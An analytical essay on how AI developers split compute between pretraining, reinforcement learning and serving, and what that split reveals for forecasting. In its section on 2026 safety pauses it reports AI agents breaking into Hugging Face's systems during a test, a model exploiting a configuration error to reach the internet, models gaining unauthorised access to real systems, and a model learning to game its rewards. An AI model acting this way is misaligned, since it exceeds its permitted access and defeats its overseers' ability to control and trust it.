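The total gain is 35 points whether the developer adds RL or longer answers first, but the order changes how much credit each gets. If RL comes first, it gets credit for 8 points and longer answers for 27. If longer answers come first, they get credit for 2 points and RL for 33. Ord counts RL first when he concludes that most of the benefit of early reasoning models came from inference. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the model that Anthropic probably built it on, and Sonnet 3.7 could productively use about 30 times more tokens. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* warns that the newer model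 may differ in more than its reasoning training, which would make both ways of dividing the credit uncertain.

Ord's split is still right for costs. A developer pays for RL once but pays for longer answers every time someone asks a question, so having more users spreads the cost of training but not the cost of longer answers. Peter, the forum commenter, noted an exception in which a developer collects the good answers from expensive runs and trains the next model on them. That model may then answer well with less reasoning, which turns some of the recurring cost into a one-off cost, though nobody outside the developers knows how much.

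What consumers will pay may limit how far test-time compute can scale. In his replies, Ord assumes people pay about $1 a day for a subscription and guesses that most would pay no more than $10. He says cheaper computation allows about three times as much inference each year at the same price. He estimates that matching a GPT-sized step would take 1,000 times as much inference. On his figures, the higher price would cover the first tenfold increase, and falling computing costs would cover the remaining hundredfold in about four years.

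A commenter answered that longer reasoning lets models do longer, more valuable tasks, and that customers would pay more for them. The steep growth in model use by OpenAI's own staff is some evidence for this. But use also grows when a researcher starts more agents on more tasks, each with the same compute as before. An outsider would need to know how much compute went into each task to count the increase as growth in test-time compute.

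## What else changes the division of compute?

A developer can change how it divides its compute without changing its view of what improves models. In 2025 and 2026, chip contracts, the kinds of chip available and safety pauses all moved compute between uses. Outsiders learned of these shifts only from what the companies chose to publish and from some leaks.

### Chips ordered a year ahead

Anthropic usually books most of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, Hindustan Times (2026) reports. Most of the chips it used under long contracts in the third quarter of 2026 were therefore ordered between January and September 2025. Its revenue grew 12-fold between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, and Anthropic had to guess in 2025 how much demand would grow.

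If a developer overestimates customer demand, its contracts make it hard to cut spending. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, Anthropic's draft prospectus listed at least $518 billion of spending with six partners, and the company owes about 80% of that whether or not it uses the capacity. Research is the obvious use for any chips that customers don't need.

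Research's share of compute can rise without anyone deciding that research has become more valuable. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 was $9.86 billion, or $39 billion a year, and about $70 billion of its commitments fall due within 12 months, by Hindustan Times' figures. The first half's ratio of serving costs to revenue implies that serving customers costs about $10 billion a year. If demand stopped growing and that cost stayed flat while compute spending rose to $70 billion, serving would fall from 25% of the total to 14%, and research would gain 11 percentage points.

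In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had the opposite problem, so it bought the $5 billion of short-term compute. Rijo reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, which Anthropic attributed mainly to this purchase and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations.

Short-term capacity made up 51% of the quarter's compute bill but a smaller share of the chip time. That share was about 34% if short-term capacity cost twice as much per chip-hour as capacity under long contracts, and about 41% if it cost one and a half times as much. Anthropic has not said how much more it pays.

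Expensive chips can change how a developer's spending divides between research and serving, even if the division of chips stays the same. Suppose a developer has 1,000 chips under long contracts at $2 an hour and uses 650 for research and 350 for serving. It then rents 200 more at short notice for $4 an hour and keeps the same proportions, with 780 chips for research and 420 for serving. The bill is now $2,800 an hour, and serving's share of it depends on how the accounts divide the cost of the expensive chips between the two uses.

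| How the accounts charge the 200 expensive chips | Serving cost per hour | Serving share of spending | Serving share of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to serving | $1,240 | 44% | 35% |
| Everyone pays the average price | $980 | 35% | 35% |
| All to research | $840 | 30% | 35% |

It is unclear which row is closest to Anthropic's practice. Anthropic bought the capacity because of customer demand, which favours the first row, but it runs all its compute as "a single, shared resource", which favours the second. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split. If Anthropic used all the short-term capacity for customers and charged it at cost, serving took at least 51% of the quarter's spending, about twice what the first half's costs suggest. The problem will probably continue because Anthropic expects its use of short-term compute "to continue to increase in the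 near term" (quoted in The Tribune, 2026).

Compute also moves between uses within a day. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Claude was running on a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Anthropic used most of them for inference. It used some for training in the evening and paused that training during the day, when customers needed more. By Epoch AI's conversion, a million Trainium2 chips equal about 660,000 H100s, more than half of the compute it estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

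A snapshot of such a cluster can badly misrepresent how its compute is divided. If a quarter of the chips trained for eight hours each night, training would use about 8% of chip-hours, but a snapshot would show 25% during those hours and none at noon.

### Chips that limit reinforcement learning

RL on a large model needs chips with a lot of fast memory, because they have to hold the model's weights and the stored context of every rollout in progress. Suppose the weights take 1 terabyte and each rollout's context takes 10 gigabytes. A server with eight H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes, which leaves room for 10 rollouts. A rack of 72 linked chips from Nvidia's GB200 generation has about 13 terabytes, which leaves room for 1,200, or about 13 times as many per chip.

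Running more rollouts at once reduces idle time, because the chips read the weights from memory once per round of new tokens, no matter how many rollouts are running. The speedup is less than 13-fold because the chips also have to read each rollout's own context.

Adding more of the older servers doesn't fully solve the problem, because RL happens in steps and each step normally needs the weights from the one before. At 80 tokens a second, a rollout of 50,000 tokens takes more than 10 minutes. A run of 8,000 steps, the length of DeepSeek-R1's, would then take at least 58 days even with unlimited chips. At half the speed, it would take 116 days. Developers can shorten this by letting steps overlap, but the model then trains on rollouts from slightly outdated weights.

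A developer with older chips may therefore do less RL on its largest model than it wants to. OpenAI may have been in this position with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, before it had many of the racks it later used to train Astra. The chips a developer has can also lead it to use a larger share of its compute for serving, as the mix of chip generations at Colossus 1 did for Anthropic.

Better chips don't necessarily raise RL's share. Suppose that new hardware gives e times as many rollouts per GPU-hour, and that capability follows the formula with ρ, which sets how easily pretraining and RL replace each other. The useful amount of RL is then e × R instead of R, and the best split becomes:

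R/P = (b/a)^(1/(1 − ρ)) × e^(ρ/(1 − ρ))

The table shows the result when the two uses have equal weight and new chips double the output of RL.

| ρ | Best RL share before | Best RL share after |
|---|---|---|
| −1, each depends heavily on the other | 50% | 41% |
| 0, the original formula | 50% | 50% |
| 2/3, each can largely replace the other | 50% | 80% |

In the first case, the developer needs fewer GPU-hours of RL to keep up with its pretraining, so it moves some of them to pretraining. In the last, RL now takes less compute than pretraining to get the same gain. The weights a and b are the same throughout, so in both cases an outsider would be wrong to read the new share as a change in the developer's beliefs about RL.

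### Safety pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, describes how the company slowed its research afterwards. OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever a job could execute code or reach the internet through tools, then reviewed each job to decide whether it could restart. It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models meant for release.

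OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer while it did smaller training runs and tests. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

Within weeks, OpenAI paused a second time after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed RL and internal inference on its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as reported in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

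Anthropic also had incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside tests, and it then paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a task together with the software in which the model attempts it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that most RL had resumed but that some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better monitoring system.

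Safety pauses affect RL more than pretraining because the model only predicts text during pretraining, while during RL it may write and run programs for hours, with tools that can reach other computers if a barrier fails.

OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, probably all in the third quarter. If a developer that normally uses half of its training chips for RL stopped all RL for 25 days and used those chips for other work, RL's share would fall to 36% for the quarter and 47% for the year. The effect at OpenAI was probably smaller, because the August pause covered only certain models, and some of the work that took over Astra's chips that month may also have been RL.

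OpenAI slowed down partly because Astra had become so capable at cyberattacks, and it described its research progress as rapid. The drop in RL's share in that quarter therefore doesn't suggest that OpenAI had lost faith in RL, since the share could fall just when RL is working well.

Safety work can also raise RL's share. OpenAI now monitors all RL that uses tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the inference it checks. If rollouts take 80% of RL's chip time, monitoring them adds 16% to RL's compute. If a developer with equal pretraining and RL counted this monitoring as part of RL, it would report an RL share of 54% instead of 50%, though the model would learn nothing more.

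A shortage of sound tasks, or of people to check them, can limit RL even when a developer has spare chips and expects high returns. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of RL on its Mythos Preview model because the model was learning to game its rewards, so that compute went into no released model. By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, so in April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for faults and put those back only after fixing them. It also temporarily moved some researchers from pretraining and RL to security work.

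Neither company said how many chips the pauses affected. Both wrote about the pauses afterwards, so someone estimating OpenAI's compute split in early August would not have known that part of its RL had stopped.

### What companies choose to publish

Companies choose what to disclose about their compute, and a large RL figure is also marketing. When xAI showed its launch slide for Grok 4, it was competing for customers, staff and investors, and RL was widely associated with recent progress. Cursor had another reason to publish the share of Composer 2's compute that it had spent itself, because users had just found out that the model was built on a Moonshot model. Neither company would have gained much from announcing a small share.

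This creates a selection effect. Suppose ten developers use between 5% and 60% of their training compute for RL, and only the two above 50% announce it. An outsider who hears both announcements could wrongly conclude that the industry has reached parity between RL and pretraining. The low RL shares for Google and Alibaba are outside estimates by Kourabi and Patel.

Filings are much more reliable than launch slides because a company can face lawsuits and penalties for misleading investors in a filing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes a prospectus as the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. This requirement makes it harder to publish only good news. The first version of Anthropic's prospectus, on 26 October, had no third-quarter results, and some readers suspected that the company was hiding them. thezvi replied that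 26 days after the end of a quarter was too soon for full statements, and expected them in the next amendment. Anthropic published them a week later, including its operating loss.

Anthropic has a motive to book compute as research instead of serving, which could affect the reported split. Doing so raises the share of revenue left after serving costs, which investors like to see, without changing the total loss. If $1 billion of the research compute in the first half of 2026 had really served customers, Anthropic would have kept 79% of its revenue after serving costs instead of 85%, and the upper limit on serving's share of compute spending would have been 38% instead of 27%. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but it uses one pool of chips for everything, which leaves room for judgement in classifying compute, and Rijo notes that the interim figures are unaudited.

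Leaked investor papers are also a kind of sales pitch. A company raising money wants to look promising, but it has reason not to exaggerate too much because it will have to face the same investors later. Anthropic's filings can be used to check some of the figures that reached the press earlier. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites the Wall Street Journal's figures for the first two quarters of 2026, and thezvi cites Bloomberg's for the third.

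| Anthropic, 2026 | Reported before the filing | Filed |
|---|---|---|
| First-quarter revenue | $4.8 billion | $4.73 billion |
| Second-quarter revenue | $10.9 billion (projection) | $11.56 billion |
| Second-quarter operating profit | $559 million (projection) | $974 million |
| Third-quarter revenue | $16.8 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Third-quarter adjusted operating margin | 11% | 15% |

The revenue figures were within about 6%. The profit projection was much further off, but the implied costs were only about 2% too low, because profit is a small difference between two large numbers. A compute split is a ratio of costs, so leaked totals this accurate would be good enough to estimate it. The weak point is how the company sorts compute into categories, which seldom leaks with the totals.

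Leaked drafts also go out of date quickly. The draft prospectus described by CNA in late September put Anthropic's deal with SpaceX's AI unit at up to $84.5 billion and its deal with Microsoft at $31.4 billion. A month later, the public filing put the SpaceX deal at up to $120.5 billion and the Microsoft deal at at least $44.9 billion, presumably because Anthropic had agreed to buy more.

The most reliable documents have the broadest categories. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't separate training from other research, and OpenAI's leaked accounts don't separate pretraining from RL. For the split between pretraining and RL, outsiders depend on launch slides, company announcements and estimates, whose publishers face the least serious consequences for errors.

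### Splits that last for years

A forecaster could reply that these factors matter much less over several years than in a single quarter. Pauses end, new contracts replace old ones, and a developer that wanted more RL would eventually buy the chips for it. If RL used half of a developer's training compute for three years, through shortages and safety pauses, temporary causes would be a poor explanation for that share.

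That is right for temporary shocks. The 25 days of pauses in the example cut RL's share by 14 percentage points for the quarter but by 3 for the year. Over three years, they would cut it by about 1.

If a company always books some serving as research, averaging ten years of its accounts won't remove the error. Nor will averaging remove a persistent selection effect in what companies announce. Contracts can also keep a split in place for a long time. Anthropic's commitments to Amazon, for example, run to 2036. But if the chips can do several kinds of work, a contract fixes the total amount of compute more than how it is divided.

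There is also little long-run data. Anthropic's amended prospectus covers only seven quarters. The fall in serving's share from early 2025 to early 2026 is probably more than noise, though it came during a shortage of chips. No developer has published several years of figures for pretraining and RL, so the reply can't yet be tested on the split between them, which matters most for identifying the driver of progress.

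A developer's response to a shock may be better evidence of the returns it expects than its average split of compute. During a pause it has to find other work for its chips, and afterward it can leave them there or move them back. OpenAI restarted its large RL run within ten days of announcing that the run was on hold, and resumed RL on the day the September pause ended. It went back to RL despite having good alternative uses for the chips, and after paying for stronger isolation and monitoring. This is decent evidence that it expected high returns from RL, although it had planned the large run before the pause and would have wanted to finish models it had already begun.

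## How useful has the division of compute been for forecasting?

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes a leading developer whose AI systems take over its research during 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how much compute that developer would have and what share would go to each use. The table shows the main shares, and monitoring takes the remaining 2% to 4%.

| Use of compute | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
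|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Pretraining's share of those runs | 60% | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 13% |

Dean based the 2024 figures on OpenAI's reported compute costs, Altman's count of the words the company generated each day, and guesses about its training runs. He called the shares "a best guess not an informed forecast".

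His reasoning supports only about half of the 40% for training runs. He describes 100,000 H100s pretraining for four months and the same number doing RL for two and a half months. That is 650,000 chip-months, or 22% of what his average of 250,000 chips would provide in a year.

Later estimates put the share lower still. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $480 million on final training runs in 2024, about 7% of the $6.8 billion that Epoch AI estimates it spent on research and serving together. Other research took about 66%, while Dean's shares for synthetic data, experiments and AI researchers add up to 25%. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because Dean's training share seems to include attempts at large runs that never led to a release, which Denain and Wu count as other research.

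Dean's forecast of total compute was much more accurate. He expected the leading developer to average a million H100-equivalents in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from about 0.4 or 0.5 million at the start of that year to 1.74 million at the end, so its average was probably close to a million.

The wrong share matters because Dean's forecast of training run size is proportional to it. He projected a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP between July 2025 and February 2026. In July 2026 the largest run Epoch AI knew of was still Grok 4's, which was an eighth of that size. With a 7% share instead of 40%, Dean would have forecast 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, much closer to the size of Grok 4's run. Developers may have secretly done larger runs, but the share is the most likely source of the error.

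Dean's shares for 2027 can't be evidence that the scenario will happen, because they depend on it. He raises experiments to 35% because he assumes that AI researchers will by then be plentiful and short of compute for testing their ideas.

### How much the shares matter in later models

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), from the group behind *AI 2027*, treats compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training as separate inputs. With median settings, it forecasts that AI will take over all of a developer's coding work in 2032, compared with 2027 or 2028 in the group's earlier model. Most of the delay comes from a change in how the group modeled the speedup AI gives research before it can do all the coding. In most of the new model's simulations, software accounts for more of the progress than training compute does.

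Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of how AI could affect the economy, calculates the split between training and inference instead of assuming it. The result depends on what the user assumes about technology and investment, so comparing it with a real developer's split could help test those assumptions.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give enough of their mathematics for a reader to work out how much a change in the shares would matter. They forecast a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks, measured by how long they take skilled people, that it completes half the time. In their model, the horizon grows like this:

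growth in time horizon = 0.45 × (growth in training compute + 0.95 × growth in experiment compute)

Growth here means growth in the logarithm. The 0.45 is how strongly the horizon responds to training compute, and the 0.95 reflects how experiments lead to better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, so only the total matters. If growth in total compute halves, growth in the horizon also halves.

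OpenAI projects that its spending will slow from about 2028. Under that projection, the model predicts that AI systems would reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay is seven years if the test is success on 80% of tasks instead of 50%. The model assumes that compute, not the number of researchers, limits the search for better algorithms, so it would be wrong if AI researchers could speed up progress a lot without more chips.

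An appendix gives a formula for the error if the shares change. The error equals (experiment share − 0.95 × training share) × (difference between the two growth rates). The table applies this formula to a hypothetical year in which research compute triples, ignoring the delay before experiments produce benefits.

| Training's share of research compute | Growth in time horizon that year |
|---|---|
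| Stays at 10% | 2.6 times |
| Rises from 10% to 20% | 3.4 times |
| Falls from 10% to 5% | 2.0 times |

Doubling the training share would bring the forecast forward by about three months, as a one-time gain. By the formula, the best training share is about 51%, and moving there from 10% would bring the forecast forward by about six months. A slowdown in total compute delays the one-month horizon by four years, so in this model total compute matters much more than how it is split.

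If OpenAI's training share was near 10% in 2024, the formula implies that the company wasted a lot of compute on experiments. More likely, the formula undervalues experiments or leaves out another benefit they provide.

The formula does not separate pretraining from RL. Whitfill and colleagues estimated the 0.45 by comparing larger and smaller models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose training was mostly pretraining. If most growth in training compute now comes from RL, and Ord is right that RL brings less progress per tenfold increase in compute, 0.45 is too high. The forecast would then be too optimistic even if total compute grew as expected.

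### Did the split give any warning?

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, is the best record for testing this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two joined straight lines to the best score over time. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 a year afterwards.

That date is uncertain because only 17 models set the record during the period. The 90% range runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI finds a similar change in METR's time horizon in October 2024, but the forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates it to February or March.

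Public evidence about RL's share came later:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 April 2024 | Epoch AI's best estimate of when its index sped up |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models |
| March 2025 | METR's first report on time horizons notes that progress may have sped up |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI releases o3, with a chart showing ten times o1's training compute |
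| 9 July 2025 | xAI shows its slide of RL level with pretraining |
| 9 February 2026 | Cursor announces that post-training used more compute than pretraining |

The slide came 15 months after Epoch AI's best estimate of when the change happened, almost 11 months after the latest date in its range, and 10 months after the release of o1-preview. Whichever date is used, the public evidence on the split came after the change in capability.

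The slide trailed people's recognition of the change by less than it trailed the change itself. It appeared four months after METR's first hint of faster progress, and before Epoch AI's analysis, which uses data up to December 2025. A forecaster in July 2025 who was unsure whether the hint was real could have taken the slide as modest support for it.

Earlier disclosure of the compute split might not have helped much either, because RL's share was still tiny when o1 brought a jump in capability. Epoch AI estimates that RL for o3 took about 10% as much compute as pretraining. If o1 used a tenth of that, its RL took about 1% as much as pretraining. An outsider who knew this in September 2024 could easily have dismissed RL as unimportant. The tenfold increase in RL compute over the next few months would have been a better signal than its share.

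Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 cannot confirm the slide, because the estimate is partly based on the slide. Epoch AI assumed that RL used between 10% and 100% as much compute as pretraining. The lower figure matches o3, and the slide implies the upper one.

It is also unclear how much of the acceleration RL caused. Models without reasoning training sped up too, gaining only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5. GPT-4 was far ahead of other models when it came out, which made the following year look slow and the recovery look like an acceleration.

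Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines that rise 6 points a year for models without reasoning training and 14 for reasoning models. This suggests that September 2024 was the turning point and that RL played a larger role.

The kinds of tasks that improved are stronger evidence about the cause. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the three measures that accelerated consist mostly of mathematics and programming tasks, where RL works well. A fourth, WeirdML V2, did not accelerate. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, a setting that recent RL has not focused on.

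The pattern is what we would expect if RL were driving progress, and Epoch AI found it without knowing how any developer divided its compute. However, WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, and RL, longer answers and more use of inference all arrived within a few months of each other, so the benchmarks cannot separate their effects.

### The trend continued while the split changed

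The index rose at almost the same rate before and after GPT-5:

| Period | Best score at start | Best score at end | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 136.6 | 150.0 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 150.0 | 162.5 | 14.9 |

Over these two periods, RL probably went from a very small share of training compute to a large one, and OpenAI went from reusing an old base model to training new ones. In August 2025, extending a straight line through the first two scores would have given a forecast of 162.4 for June 2026, within 0.1 points of the actual score, with no information about compute. The match is this close partly by luck, because individual scores usually fall a point or more from the trend.

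Some forecasters who looked at the split expected a slowdown. In December 2025, Epoch AI repeated its warning about the limits to RL growth. *METR time horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once RL accounted for a sizable fraction of compute spending.

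The index showed no slowdown by June 2026. No model released between then and mid-August beat Claude Fable 5, but the record also stood for more than three months after o1 came out in December 2024. The forecast for time horizons is harder to check because METR was measuring horizons of roughly 17 hours by April 2026, and it considers values above 16 hours less reliable, according to Globaia. That forecast could also still come true in 2027.

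There is even some evidence of faster progress. Globaia, a secondary source, reports that METR estimated in November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. It also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusions on it. The check could have given a rare outside look at how a developer splits its compute.

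The forecasts of a slowdown may have failed so far because RL had more room to grow than the forecasters thought. Some developers seem to have started with only a small share of their compute on RL. New base models or better methods may also have made up for slower RL growth. In each case, overall progress could continue steadily while its causes changed.

A change in what drives progress is hard to see in the total gain. Suppose the index gains 6 points a year from whatever drove progress before reasoning models and 8 points from RL compute that grows tenfold a year, for a total of 14. RL compute then reaches the limit of the developer's budget and can grow only fourfold a year. If the gain from RL is proportional to the logarithm of the growth in compute, RL now contributes 4.8 points and the total falls to 10.8.

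After a year of slower growth, the index would be 3.2 points below its old trend. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model extends about 3.5 points below the trend in late 2026, so a forecaster could not yet be confident that anything had changed. Good data on the split would be most useful here, because it could show that RL was reaching its limit up to a year before the benchmarks did. But to forecast the size of the slowdown, the forecaster would also need to know that RL contributed 8 of the 14 points, which the split does not show.

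### How far one disclosure should move a forecaster

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to learn from a report that RL has reached half of training compute. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that there are only two explanations for RL's growth:

- RL has higher lasting returns than forecasters had thought, in which case the chance of its reaching half is 0.8.
- RL only caught up from a low base, in which case the chance is 0.6.

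If the forecaster starts by thinking the two equally likely, the calculation goes like this:

1. The chance that returns are higher and RL reaches half is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40.
2. The chance that RL only caught up and reaches half is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.
3. Once RL has reached half, the chance that returns are higher is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.30), or 57%.

The report moves the forecaster's estimate by only seven percentage points because the report is likely under either explanation. Someone who started at 20% would move to 25%, and someone who started at 80% would move to 84%.

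The effect on a forecast is even smaller. Suppose the index would rise by 15 points a year if RL's returns are higher and by 10 if RL only caught up. The average forecast rises from 12.5 points to 12.9, and that change is far smaller than the usual scatter of new models around the trend.

Real disclosures are also ambiguous. Suppose an outsider has a 50% chance of seeing a report of parity if parity is real and a 20% chance if it is not, for instance because a company drew a misleading slide. The chance of such a report is then 0.44 if returns are higher (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2) and 0.38 if RL only caught up. A forecaster who sees the report should raise the probability that returns are higher from 50% to only 54%.

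Developers learn from the same research, so clear reports from four of them may provide little more evidence than a report from one. If the four reports were independent, they would raise the forecaster's probability from 50% to 76%.

RL's share after parity would be more informative. If RL was only catching up from a low base, its share should stop rising near half. Suppose the developer's budget then grows several times over and RL's share rises to three-quarters. If that had a 50% chance under higher returns and a 10% chance under catching up, it would raise the forecaster's probability of higher returns from 57% to 87%. A second figure from the same developer, in the same unit, could therefore be much more useful than the first.
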